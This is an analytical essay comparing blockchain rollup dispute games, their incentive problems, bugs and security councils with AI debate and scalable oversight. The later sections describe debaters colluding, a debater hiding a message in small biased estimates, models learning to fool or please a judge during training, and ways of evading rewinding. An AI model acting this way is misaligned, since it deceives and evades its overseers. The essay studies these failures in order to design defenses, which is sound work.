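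Paying the winning challenger the full bond may reward honest challengers no more than paying 1% of it. With a bond of $1 million, the winner gets $10,000 under Arbitrum's 1% rule and $1 million under a full payout. But if the thief's second account wins the race to challenge 99 times out of 100, an honest challenger can expect only $10,000 on average from a full payout. The thief loses at least $990,000 under Arbitrum's rule, but an average of only $10,000 under a full payout.

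A thief who has no second account in the race can sell the victory instead. Lee describes an auction in which challengers bid for a guarantee that their dispute will finish first. A challenger who finishes later gets nothing, so each is willing to bid almost the whole reward, and the highest bidder pays the thief the second-highest bid. With n bidders, the thief's expected loss is

(1 − α) × B + 2μ/(n + 1),

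where μ is the gap between the most and the least that the reward is worth to different challengers. If α = 1, μ is 1 ETH and nine challengers bid, the thief loses 0.2 ETH, however large the bond. A more generous reward or a bigger crowd of challengers therefore makes a false claim cheaper.

Lee probably overestimates how many challengers would bid. Lee's condition for joining the auction, μ > c(n + 1), compares the cost c of taking part with the winner's gain, but every bidder pays c and only one in n wins. The condition should be μ > cn(n + 1). If taking part costs 0.01 ETH, nine challengers would bid instead of 98, which is still enough to return nearly the whole bond.

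Lee proposes two remedies. The contract could hold back the reward until every dispute about the claim has ended, then pay it by a fixed rule that favors prompt challengers. Alternatively, challengers could submit sealed decisions and reveal them later. Both remedies make it harder for a thief to wait for an honest challenge and then overtake it. But the thief, who knows before anyone else that the claim is false, could challenge it immediately and abandon the challenge if nobody else appeared.

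### When only one challenger can win

Lee and two coauthors then asked whether any choice of bond and reward could solve the problem. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, set two goals. When a claim is false, every honest challenger should at least break even on average, and the claimant and any accomplices should together lose at least a fixed share η of the bond. The model has N challengers, of whom fewer than half are accomplices. If only one challenger can win the reward, the answer depends on who decides which challenge comes first:

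| Who decides the order | What happens to honest challengers |
|---|---|
| The claimant, by auction | They never win, because an accomplice can outbid anyone with money that goes back to the claimant |
| Block producers, by auction | Competition pushes the winning bid up to the value of the reward, so nobody recovers the cost of checking |
| Chance | Each wins one time in N, so the reward has to grow with the number of challengers |

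When chance decides, honest challengers break even if

αB ≥ N × c₁ + c₂.

Here c₁ is the cost of finding the fraud and submitting a challenge, which everyone pays, and c₂ is the cost of finishing the dispute, which only the winner pays.

The first two results describe extreme cases. Lee and colleagues give the claimant complete control over transaction order within a single block, while a real challenge window lasts tens of thousands of blocks. Their theorem about block producers states that honest challengers always lose money, but its proof assumes bidding so competitive that the winner keeps almost nothing, so a challenger with few rivals could do better.

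Validity proofs make the race harder for an honest challenger to win. Lee and colleagues point out that when a single proof settles the dispute, a thief can prepare it before posting the false claim, while an honest challenger can start only once the claim is public. This applies to designs like Base's, though a bond of 0.05 ETH would do little to deter a thief anyway.

### Sharing the reward

Lee and colleagues argue that the problem largely disappears if every valid challenger gets an equal share of the reward. The order of challenges no longer matters, so nobody can gain by paying to challenge first. An accomplice collects one share instead of the whole reward.

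The bond still has to grow with the number of challengers, however. Each share is αB/N and has to cover the full cost of a challenge, so the condition is

αB ≥ N × (c₁ + c₂).

This asks for more than a random draw does, because everyone now has to finish the dispute. Suppose that finding the fraud costs $10, finishing a dispute costs $1,000, and the winners get the entire bond:

| Challengers | Smallest bond, one winner drawn at random | Smallest bond, all winners share |
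|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,100 | $10,100 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $101,000 |
| 1,000 | $11,000 | $1,010,000 |

Lee and colleagues also give a condition that does not include N. With A accomplices and a total cost of c per challenge, a bond of cA/(1 − η) is enough. If there are 40 accomplices and they and the claimant must lose at least 80% of the bond, the required bond is 200c. But the formula applies only while accomplices make up more than 1 − η of the challengers, which here means fewer than 200 challengers. The bond stays constant up to that point because it is already large enough for 200 challengers. With 1,000 challengers, it would have to be 1,000c. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but it greatly weakens their claim that sharing removes the problem of scale.

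Their assumption that accomplices are a minority is harder to defend, since opening accounts is free. Suppose the shared reward is $1 million, three honest people challenge, and each extra challenge costs the thief $1,000. The thief does best with 52 accounts, which collect 52 of the 55 shares. Including the cost of those challenges, the thief loses about $107,000 instead of $1 million, and each honest challenger gets about $18,000. Sharing the reward is still better than giving it all to a single winner, which might let the thief lose almost nothing. Destroying half the bond would guarantee a loss of at least $500,000, however many accounts the thief opened.

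Paying every challenger who finishes a dispute would also encourage challengers to repeat each other's work. That would undo some of the progress made by BoLD and Dave, which prevent duplicate challenges so that honest strangers can defend one claim together.

The model has only one stage and publicly known costs, and it omits the fee refunds that the Arbitrum Foundation planned to pay. Its requirement that every honest challenger break even is also stricter than a rollup needs, since one challenger is enough to stop a false claim, and someone with $10 million on the rollup would willingly challenge at a loss. Lee and colleagues reply that safety would then depend on who happened to be taking part. Their results are therefore best read as a case against relying on rewards alone, which Arbitrum, with its 1% payout, does not do.

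### Many names on one machine

Extra accounts cause trouble even when nobody lies. The rewards described in the previous section, for checkers who rerun every batch, are meant for many independent operators. But a rollup's contracts can count only registered identities, so an operator who has run the software once can claim the reward under ten names.

In October 2026 Anchuri and colleagues calculated how many separate operators such a reward can support. Running a machine costs c an hour, each identity costs a further d, and all identities share the reward equally. If the total reward never falls as identities join, an arrangement with one identity per operator can last only if the number of operators A satisfies

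A ≤ 1 + 2d/c.

When the total reward R is fixed, one identity earns p = R/A − d before the machine cost c. Operators stay only if p is at least c. An operator with two identities would earn 2(R/(A + 1) − d), which is no more than p only if p ≤ 2d/(A − 1). Both conditions can hold only if c ≤ 2d/(A − 1), which is the same bound rearranged.

On Arbitrum One, a machine costs about $1.00 an hour, and the proofs that TRACE requires add $0.91 for each identity. At these costs, the upper bound on independent operators is 2.82, so the reward can support only two. To cover the costs of ten operators, a rollup would have to pay at least $19.10 an hour. At that reward, an operator who added a second identity would earn $0.65 an hour more after costs, and every other operator's share would fall below its costs.

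The rollup can make identities more expensive by lengthening the trace. With 16 times as many values, an identity costs $14.27 an hour and the limit rises to 29 operators. Each identity then keeps 46 machines busy and costs $10,400 a month, for a total of $301,000 across all 29. This work serves only to discourage extra identities. Cheaper machines also raise the limit. At the original trace length, an operator who owns the hardware pays about $0.41 an hour, which raises the limit from two to five.

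Anchuri and colleagues also consider a reward that shrinks once there are too many identities. In their example, 30 identities share $90 an hour, but 31 would share only $31 and 32 would get nothing. Once there are 30, nobody gains by adding another. But 15 operators with two identities each would be just as stable, and the rollup couldn't distinguish them from 30 separate operators. Anyone willing to spend about $2.80 an hour on a machine and two identities could also eliminate everyone else's reward.

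These calculations assume that operators act separately and don't sell each other their traces. Even operators who meet both conditions may not fail independently. If all 29 ran the same software, a bug could give them all the same wrong result.

### Two copies of one model

A rollup's honest participant can come from an open group of people with money at stake, whereas a debate has only two debaters, and developers usually use the same model for both. *How to Avoid Debate* lists three assumptions behind debate: the models have the right incentives to argue against each other, they are equally capable, and one of them is truthful.

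Copies are likely to share errors. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions wrongly. Half of these errors come from a flaw in its training that no copy can see, and a copy playing the opponent misses 20% of the rest. Then 6% of all answers are wrong and go unchallenged. If the opponent missed 20% of all errors, regardless of their cause, the figure would be 2%. Further opponents help only if they differ from the first:

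| Opponents | Wrong answers that go unchallenged |
|---|---|
| One copy | 6.0% |
| Two copies | 5.2% |
| Any number of copies | At least 5.0% |
| One copy and a different model that catches 30% of the errors the copy misses | 4.2% |

A fairly weak critic whose blind spots differ from the claimant's is more useful than any number of good copies of the claimant. Paying or counting critics without checking where they came from would repeat the rollup's mistake of counting names without checking whether they run on separate machines.

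Debaters could also collude. When one debater's loss is the other's gain, two copies that cared about their combined reward would lose nothing by letting a false answer stand. Training doesn't directly encourage this, since it reinforces whatever wins on each side, but the reward wouldn't deter it either. Similarly, someone who challenges their own claim on a rollup gets the whole bond back if it all goes to the winner. Arbitrum makes self-challenge expensive by guaranteeing the winner only 1% of the bond. The counterpart in debate would be a penalty that neither debater collects. For example, developers could have experts recheck a random sample of verdicts and penalize both debaters whenever the judge had accepted a false answer.

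Using two different models would reduce both risks but could make the debate less equal. On a rollup, a cleverer liar has little advantage, because the computation determines every move the honest party makes. The same is true of doubly-efficient debate, where the task comes with explicit instructions. But when debaters construct their own arguments, the stronger one can choose arguments whose flaws the weaker one can't find. Prover-estimator debate also loses its guarantee in that case. To keep the debaters equal and still get independent criticism, developers could use two copies of one model as the main debaters and let different models add objections.

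### Winning honestly with another aim

Even an honest debater who wins for the right reasons may have another goal. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and many true arguments would prove it. The debater can choose those that also suggest neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though the debate is not about the cause.

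Holland and colleagues analyze this problem in the protocol where a debater states a probability for each human judgement. The rules have to allow small errors because both sides can only estimate these probabilities. A debater can use that allowance to shift each estimate slightly in a chosen direction. Each shift is too small for the opponent to challenge, and the chance of winning barely changes. Over many rounds, the shifts can add up to a clear message about a question outside the debate.

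As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average leaning over a series of recent estimates. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, so a series of 100 estimates can reveal a leaning about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable from a single estimate. The judge has to check the whole series, however, so debate saves the judge less work. The analysis is theoretical and measures how much information a transcript contains. It doesn't show how strongly such a message would influence a person.

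A rollup claimant has no such freedom, because the program allows only one correct history. But whoever orders the transactions can put their own trades first, and the result will still pass the fraud-proof check as long as the rollup executed the transactions correctly.

### Doing without the opponent

If developers can't be sure that either debater is honest, the judge could question a single model without assuming that model is honest. *How to Avoid Debate* applies this idea to tasks with fixed instructions, some of which ask a person a question. The model carries out the task and records every question and answer. The judge uses cryptographic methods to check that the record leads to the claimed result while reading only a small part of the record. People then answer a random sample of the questions again to check the recorded answers.

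Random checks work only if a false result requires many false answers. The method therefore assumes that the computation is robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the answers would not change the result. The number of human judgements then grows in proportion to 1/ε. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because an earlier proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules out a method that works for every computation.

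In the earlier example, a claim needs support from a majority of 99 papers. A liar has to misreport at least 17 papers if only 33 support the claim, but just one if 49 do. The next table compares debate, where an honest opponent points out a false answer, with random checks that have at least a 95% chance of finding a false answer.

| Task | False answers a liar needs | Human judgements with an honest opponent | Human judgements with random checks |
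|---|---|---|---|
| 99 papers, 33 in support | 17 | 1 | 15 |
| 99 papers, 49 in support | 1 | 1 | 95 |
| 1,000 contract clauses, one mismatch | 1 | 1 | 950 |

The judge doesn't know in advance which of the first two rows applies, so dropping the opponent replaces an assumption about the debaters with an assumption about the question.

*How to Avoid Debate* suggests using redundancy to make tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but much less against a liar who can choose which answers to falsify. If 17 people judged each of the 1,000 clauses, the liar would need to falsify only nine of the 17,000 answers, a majority of those about the mismatched clause. The judge would have to check about 4,800 answers to have a 95% chance of finding one of the nine, which is more work than having one person read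 every clause.

A second version of the method needs only one outside query but assumes that the source of answers is a low-degree polynomial, a formula with a rigid algebraic structure. This assumption doesn't fit human judgement. Anyone can convert a database into such a formula, but evaluating it at a single point generally involves every entry, so someone the judge trusts has to do that work.

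Both versions have to stop the model from changing its record during questioning. The record may be too long for the judge to read, so the judge asks for individual entries, and a dishonest model could adapt each answer to earlier questions. *How to Avoid Debate* prevents this by making the model commit to its record in advance. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses developers' control over the machine running the model. They save the model's complete state once it has fixed its record, ask for one entry, then restore the saved state before asking for the next. The model never remembers the other questions, so its answers can't depend on them. The cross-examination that OpenAI's researchers added to debate relies on a similar idea.

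Rewinding requires no cryptography, and the honest model's work grows only in proportion to the size of the task. Rollups can't use it, because claimants run their own machines. As Guan and colleagues emphasize, rewinding fails if the model can store information anywhere the developers don't restore, such as in a file on another server. The research agent in the UK AISI sketch may use a whole datacenter, so developers would have to question it on an isolated machine.

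Guan and colleagues tested their method with the kind of judge used in the 2018 debate experiment, a classifier that sees six pixels of a handwritten digit. The task was to determine whether the classifier identified the image as a particular digit for most of as many as 67 million selections of its pixels. The verifier needed about 80 of the classifier's answers and took an eighth as long as the full computation. The prover took about 60 times as long as the full computation. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images on which the vote was lopsided and reported runs only with honest provers, so the protection against liars is supported by their proof but wasn't tested in these runs. They also note that, for a simple majority vote, the judge could have sampled about 80 answers directly, without a prover. The method is meant for tasks in which later questions depend on earlier answers, but the experiment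 didn't include any.

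## When the referee is wrong

An honest participant can find the error, afford the dispute, make every move in time and still lose, because the contract that picks the winner and the emulator that runs the final step can both have bugs. Optimism learned of several such bugs within ten weeks of opening its disputes to the public.

### Optimism's first summer

When OP Mainnet opened its dispute game on June 10, 2024, outside auditors had reviewed the safeguards around the game but not the game itself. Zach Obront had objected to this before the vote, in a reply to the launch proposal, *Protocol Upgrade #7*. Obront estimated at least an 80% chance that the game still contained critical bugs, because the code was very complex and unaudited, and wanted to wait for an audit contest planned for July. Obront also worried that the safety of several billion dollars would depend on people noticing a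 wrong verdict and overriding it in time.

OP Labs had deliberately left the game out of the audit. Its policy classified code by the harm a bug could do, and it held that bugs in the game or the emulator could interrupt service or hurt Optimism's reputation but not lose users' money, because the safeguards were supposed to catch any wrong verdict before the bridge paid out. OP Labs also argued that running the system in public was one of the best ways to gain confidence in it.

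Three audits followed, by Spearbit, Cantina and Code4rena. By August 17, according to The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024), the Optimism Foundation had closed the game to the public again. Mofi Taiwo, in *Upgrade Proposal #10*, listed twelve flaws for repair. OP Labs rated two of them high, three medium and seven low, and nobody had exploited any. These are the five most serious:

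| Flaw | What an attacker might have done | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The emulator did not check the limits of memory requests | Run their own code inside the emulator and so change its result | High |
| The contract gave the program the wrong block number | Defeat a true claim about block 13 with a computation that runs on to block 14 | High |
| The pre-image oracle accepted calculations that had run out of gas | Replace a correct piece of data with an error message | Medium |
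| One way of uploading large data skipped the waiting period | Insert false data before anyone could object | Medium |
| Honest players got too little extra time near the end | Make them lose bonds, though the claim would still get the right verdict | Medium |

The third flaw came from a shortcut for cryptographic functions that take too many steps to emulate quickly. The base chain runs these functions itself and stores the answer in the pre-image oracle, the contract that supplies outside data. An attacker could request such a calculation with too little gas, which would make the function fail and overwrite the correct answer with the failure. The base chain would then execute the disputed step correctly, but with bad data.

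OP Labs generally rated a flaw as medium severity if exploiting it required playing a dispute to its deepest level, where the bonds are large. In the discussion below *Upgrade Proposal #10*, a delegate contested its rating of the memory flaw, pointing out that Cantina had called the flaw critical. OP Labs had lowered the rating because it believed protections in the programming language made an attack infeasible, and nobody had produced a working one.

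The audits also missed three problems that surfaced through a bug bounty or daily operation. Granite, the upgrade that repaired the game, fixed all three. One was that the emulator had about 1.1 gigabytes of memory and never freed any of it. It had run out of memory on a test network and nearly run out on OP Mainnet.

While the game was closed, only a claimant run by OP Labs could post claims. The switch also reset every pending withdrawal, so a user who had started one six days before the upgrade would wait 13 days in all. Token holders approved Granite, which was due on September 11, 2024. Its last step reopened the game. Under the same policy as before, outside auditors did not review the repairs.

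L2BEAT's governance team supported the repairs but criticized the policy. It warned that a system that keeps falling back on its safeguards loses the confidence it will need once they are gone. It also quoted Donno's argument that an attacker could spend heavily on false claims, then announce that they have found a bug that makes defenders lose their bonds. Nobody can tell whether this is true, but people may stop contributing to the defense. Arbitrum relies on strangers pooling their money to meet high bonds, and the same bluff could deter them.

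Optimism has since found more flaws of this kind. Its *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes a function that checks signatures and ignores surplus input. An attacker could have called it on the rollup with so much surplus that no transaction on the base chain was large enough to repeat the call. The emulator would never have received the answer, and honest players could not have completed the dispute. The second flaw arose because Ethereum lowered its maximum transaction size, which shows that a referee can become wrong without anyone changing its code. Optimism fixed this flaw before it could affect a live rollup.

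### A sound protocol with unsound software

Arbitrum's developers have proved that the true claim wins under BoLD, but their proof covers only the protocol, so the software has to be checked separately. In 2023 two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent 20 engineer-weeks reviewing that software while Offchain Labs was still writing it. *Arbitrum Chains Challenge Protocol v2* (Iglesias and Monica, 2023) lists their 34 findings, eight of them high-severity. They found no flaw in the protocol's specification, although checking its proofs was not their main task.

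The reviewers mostly found duplicated code and room for optimization in the contracts. The software that plays the game for an honest participant had more serious problems, because it made decisions without checking the contracts' actual state. If an attacker's transaction landed just before an honest player's, the software could stall or lose track of moves it should have been defending. It also miscalculated clocks, counting one timer twice and leaving out another. Offchain Labs fixed some of these problems during the review.

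Iglesias and Monica did not assess BoLD's economic incentives or its connections to the rest of Arbitrum. They recommended that Offchain Labs write an emergency plan, so that people could make moves by hand if the software failed. Without such a plan, the party with the right answer would have no way to deliver it, as at Kroma, where a misconfigured virtual machine caused a dispute.

### What stands between a wrong verdict and a payout

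Optimism designed its defenses on the assumption that the game has bugs. Software watches every dispute and raises an alarm if a verdict contradicts the rollup's real state. After the verdict, the bridge waits another 3.5 days before it pays. During that time a guardian, a role with emergency powers, can invalidate the one bad dispute, pause all withdrawals or go back to allowing only approved claimants. OP Labs warns in its emergency instructions that a thief can collect if an alarm about a wrong verdict stays open for more than 3.5 days and nobody has invalidated the dispute.

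After the August closure, OP Labs proposed a rule for choosing among these responses. If a bug is expensive to exploit, developers disclose it immediately and strike out any dispute that uses it. Optimism later estimated that the attacker would then forfeit about 300 ETH in bonds. If a bug is cheap to exploit, the guardian closes the game before developers disclose the bug.

These defenses change the assumption that one honest participant is enough. Any honest participant can notice a wrong verdict when a false claim exploits a bug, but stopping the claim also requires the people who hold the emergency powers to act.

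### When a council may step in

On most large rollups, the security council makes the final decision. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025), Vitalik Buterin describes the stages of rollup security by how freely a council can overrule the proof system. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* gives the detailed requirements.

| Stage | When the council may overrule the proof system | Other main requirements |
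|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whenever a simple majority agrees | At least five outsiders can dispute a claim |
| 1 | Whenever 75% agree, in a council of at least eight | Apart from bugs, nobody else can block withdrawals for good or approve false ones |
| 2 | Only for an error that the base chain itself can detect | Anyone can dispute a claim, and users get 30 days to leave before an unwanted upgrade |

Two valid proofs of contradictory results would be the kind of error Stage 2 allows for, but a council member's belief that something has gone wrong would not be enough.

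Some rollups met the Stage 1 requirement by giving the council everyday work. On Kinto, council members were the approved challengers, so a false claim could succeed only if all eight refused to dispute it. On Starknet, three of twelve members could take over if the company's own operator stopped producing proofs, though it was unclear whether they could run the necessary machines. In 2025, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed that the guarantee should hold even if the council became permanently inactive, with six months for rollups to adapt if the idea found support. A counterproposal, also posted on Starknet's forum as *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, argued that this requirement belonged in Stage 2.

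Scroll, a rollup that uses validity proofs, had at least four emergency upgrades between April 2025 and February 2026. The Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-04-25* (2025) describes the first, which fixed a flaw that would have let the operators get false proofs accepted and another that could have let an attacker create tokens from nothing. In May the council fixed a bug in a library that the proof software used. In August it replaced the verifier because some batches could not be proved, according to *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-08-08* (2025). In February 2026 it added a check whose absence could have stopped results from becoming final, according to *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2026-02-23* (2026).

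Arbitrum's council went further in April 2026. An attacker had stolen $292 million from Kelp DAO, a finance project, and held 30,766 ETH of it on Arbitrum One, worth $71 million according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council replaced the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to the rollup. The new version could send a message in anyone's name. The council used it to move the ETH from the attacker's account to one that nobody can use without a vote of the token holders, then restored the old contract.

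No fraud proof could have prevented this, because a dispute settles whether the rollup executed its incoming messages correctly, and the rollup had done so. People replying to the announcement mostly welcomed the rescue, but several asked what would stop the council from doing the same in a less clear case. One noted that there were no published criteria for using the power.

In May the same council dealt with a more ordinary bug, which would have let anyone send a message stripping the token holders of their power to upgrade the rollup. According to a second *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council blocked such messages about 66 hours after learning of the flaw. It had time to do so because these messages must wait out the same window that gives challengers time to object.

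### Is the guarantee still worth anything?

Critics of councils argue that if nine of twelve members can replace the contracts at will, one honest participant is enough only as long as those members behave. A delegate in the Granite discussion added that a system often in fallback mode really relies on the honesty of its council, which defeats the purpose of Stage 1. Defenders reply that unproven code needs somebody who can correct it, and they cite Optimism's first summer as proof.

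The disagreement is largely about how likely the code is to fail. Suppose a council has eight members, six of whom must agree, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. There is about a 1 in 43,000 chance that six or more are corrupt, which would let them steal the money themselves. There is a 3.8% chance that three or more are corrupt, which would let them stop the council from repairing a bug. Without a council, users lose money whenever an attacker exploits a bug.

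| Chance of an exploitable bug | Chance of loss without a council | Chance of loss with a council |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 0.0024% | 0.0024% | 0.0024% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0023% |

On these assumptions, removing the council makes sense only once the chance of an exploitable bug is below about 1 in 41,000. Nothing in the record from 2024 to 2026 suggests that any dispute system is near that level. The calculation is too favorable to councils, because their members can share an employer, a government or a piece of signing software and so fail together. It also assumes that the council notices every bug in time. Even so, the councils' defenders have the better argument for now, and an accurate description of today's rollups would mention both the honest participant and the council.

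Maintaining a council also takes effort, and giving it up doesn't necessarily make a rollup safer. L2BEAT records that on June 1, 2026, Scroll replaced its independent council, in which nine of twelve members had to agree, with a group in which three of four team members can change the contracts, and Scroll dropped to Stage 0.

### Validity proofs as referee

Base, the largest optimistic rollup, has already replaced bisection with a single validity proof, and Optimism is building tools that would let other rollups do something similar. On Base a challenger supplies the proof that a claim is false. Optimism's *ZK Dispute Game*, the specification of the new design, puts the burden on the other side:

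1. A claimant posts a claim and a bond.
2. Anyone who doubts the claim can challenge it by posting a bond, without giving a reason.
3. Someone then has to supply a validity proof of the claim before a deadline. If a valid proof arrives, the claim stands.
4. If no valid proof arrives, the claim falls, along with every later claim that builds on it.

A challenger no longer has to find the error or survive 70 moves, but a true claim can now lose because nobody manages to prove it. According to the specification, an attacker could fill the rollup with transactions that are unusually expensive to prove, and the guardian would then have to step in. The specification also assumes that the guardian is honest and quick, and that nobody can produce a convincing proof of a false claim.

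On December 3, 2026, the project published the first version of its software for posting and defending such claims, along with the programs that produce the proofs. The software defends only its own operator's claims, and a separate tool handles challenges. According to Cryptured's *Optimism releases tools for zero-knowledge dispute proofs* (2026), the release did not change how withdrawals from OP Mainnet work.

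A proof replaces the long dispute game with a verifier, a contract that accepts or rejects proofs, but verifiers have bugs too. Scroll received a report of a verifier bug on November 3, 2026. EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026) describes how an attacker could have attached a valid proof to different results. This might have let them finalize any state, including one that entitled them to money from the bridge. Scroll registered a repaired verifier a week later and said that nobody had used the flaw.

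Scroll was protected because only an approved operator could submit proofs. Anyone could have done so if the rollup had gone seven days without finalizing anything, but that never happened. Open systems try to do without approved operators, yet here the restriction kept strangers from submitting proofs to a broken referee. Scroll also has no challenge window, so nobody could have challenged a false result after its proof had passed.

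SP1, the proof system that Optimism's specification supports first, has had flaws. Blockworks' *Succinct's SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that after an earlier flaw, SP1's developer, Succinct, said of auditors that "they are not infallible". In October 2026 Succinct fixed another flaw, which could have made an SP1 verifier written in Rust approve an invalid computation (EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs*, 2026). Optimism's contract would use a different verifier.

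Running two proof systems side by side would help if they failed in different places. This is the idea behind the Stage 2 rule, under which a council may act when two valid proofs contradict each other. But one operation, a cryptographic function called the pairing check, has caused trouble in system after system:

- Granite capped its input size in 2024, because the base chain might not have been able to repeat the largest calls.
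- In July 2025 a bug in recently audited code could have let a malicious operator of ZKsync, another rollup, pass off invalid inputs as valid, according to ZKsync's *Incident Report* (2025).
- Scroll's upgrade of February 2026 concerned the same function.
- In July 2026 Chaliasos and Pham, in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, reported that their AI auditor had found a critical flaw in the pairing library of OpenVM, the proof software that Scroll uses. A malicious prover could have forged the result of any pairing check.

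The bugs differed in detail, so two systems would not necessarily have made the same mistake, but the bugs do show that independent teams struggle with the same hard parts. If both systems accept the same false result, there is no contradiction between them, and under the Stage 2 rule the council cannot intervene.

### How accurate are judges?

In AI debate the judge is the referee, and nobody expects the judge to be right every time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested how much debate helps. Two language models argued for different answers to questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Model judges reached 76%, compared with 48% without help.

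Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. When they assigned that answer at random, judges did better with debate on every type of task. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see, but the results were mixed when judges and debaters had the same information.

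In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues chose questions on which judges were likely to be biased. They recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims with help from either two opposing AI advisers or one. Debate improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points over the single adviser. The gain was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views but only 4.7 for skeptics. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Model judges scored 69.8%, or 78.5% when the researchers gave them human-like personas.

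These experiments are good evidence that an opponent helps a weak judge. But we can tell little from an average about which mistakes a debater can learn to cause, so the experiments are poor evidence of how accurate the judge would stay in training. Suppose a judge is right in 95% of ordinary debates but in only 10% of those where the liar quotes a very precise invented figure. If liars do this in 1% of debates, the judge's overall accuracy is 94%. If training teaches them to do it in 60% of debates, the same judge's accuracy falls to 44%.

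A bug in a rollup's contract may go unnoticed for years because someone has to look for it. Training searches for errors in the judge automatically, because it reinforces whatever wins. This is how the single model in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment learned to please its judge. Debate reduced the problem, presumably because the opponent could expose the tricks. It would help less against a trick that still works on the judge after the opponent has explained it.

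### Correcting a judge who makes the same mistake every time

Having several judges vote removes random errors but not the errors they share, as with copies of one debater, so monitoring has to look for patterns. Developers could mix in debates whose answers they know and check whether the judge's accuracy varies with features that should not matter, such as which side speaks last or writes more. Suppose the judge is right in 90 of 100 debates where the true side wrote more, and in 70 of 100 where the false side did. The 80% average looks unremarkable, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such tests. This method finds only patterns that someone has thought to test, and developers learn little from it about questions too hard for them to know the answers.

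An appeal needs a second judge whose mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose developers use two model judges, each wrong 10% of the time, and send every disagreement to human experts:

| How the judges' errors are related | Cases sent to experts | Wrong verdicts on which both judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 1.0% |
| Half of each judge's errors come from questions that fool both | 9.5% | 5.3% |

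The second pair agrees more often and needs less of the experts' time, so it looks better, but it lets through five times as many errors. Developers should not take a low rate of disagreement as a sign of reliability. They would also have to check some of the agreed verdicts and choose judges with different training or kinds of evidence.

AI debate could also adopt the rollups' delay between verdict and payout. Developers could wait to use each batch of verdicts as a training reward until experts had rechecked a sample. If the sample revealed a pattern of errors, they could discard the affected verdicts, much as Optimism's guardian invalidates a single dispute. If they found the flaw later, they would have to return to a copy of the model saved before the bad rewards and lose the training since then.

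OP Labs' distinction between cheap and expensive bugs would suit debate too. If a debater can fool the judge with one sentence, developers should stop using the verdicts immediately and keep the trick out of any text the models will train on. If fooling the judge takes a long and unusual argument, developers could keep using the verdicts and discard those from debates that contain such an argument.

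Someone also has to decide when to overrule the judge. If developers did so whenever a verdict surprised them, debate would be only advisory, like the proof system of a Stage 0 rollup, and they would discard the verdicts they most needed to hear. They could instead agree in advance on what justifies an override, such as the judge failing a test on questions with known answers, or several judges disagreeing. Arbitrum's critics asked for similar rules after the April transfer.

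Correcting a wrong verdict is harder in AI debate. When a rollup's referee fails, council members can rerun the transactions to learn the true state. Optimism, for example, could return to a trusted claimant within days because OP Labs could compute every result itself. Experts who hear an appeal on a question beyond human ability cannot calculate the answer. They may be able to establish that the judge is unreliable without finding out which side was right, and can then only withhold the answer or limit the system to questions that people can check.
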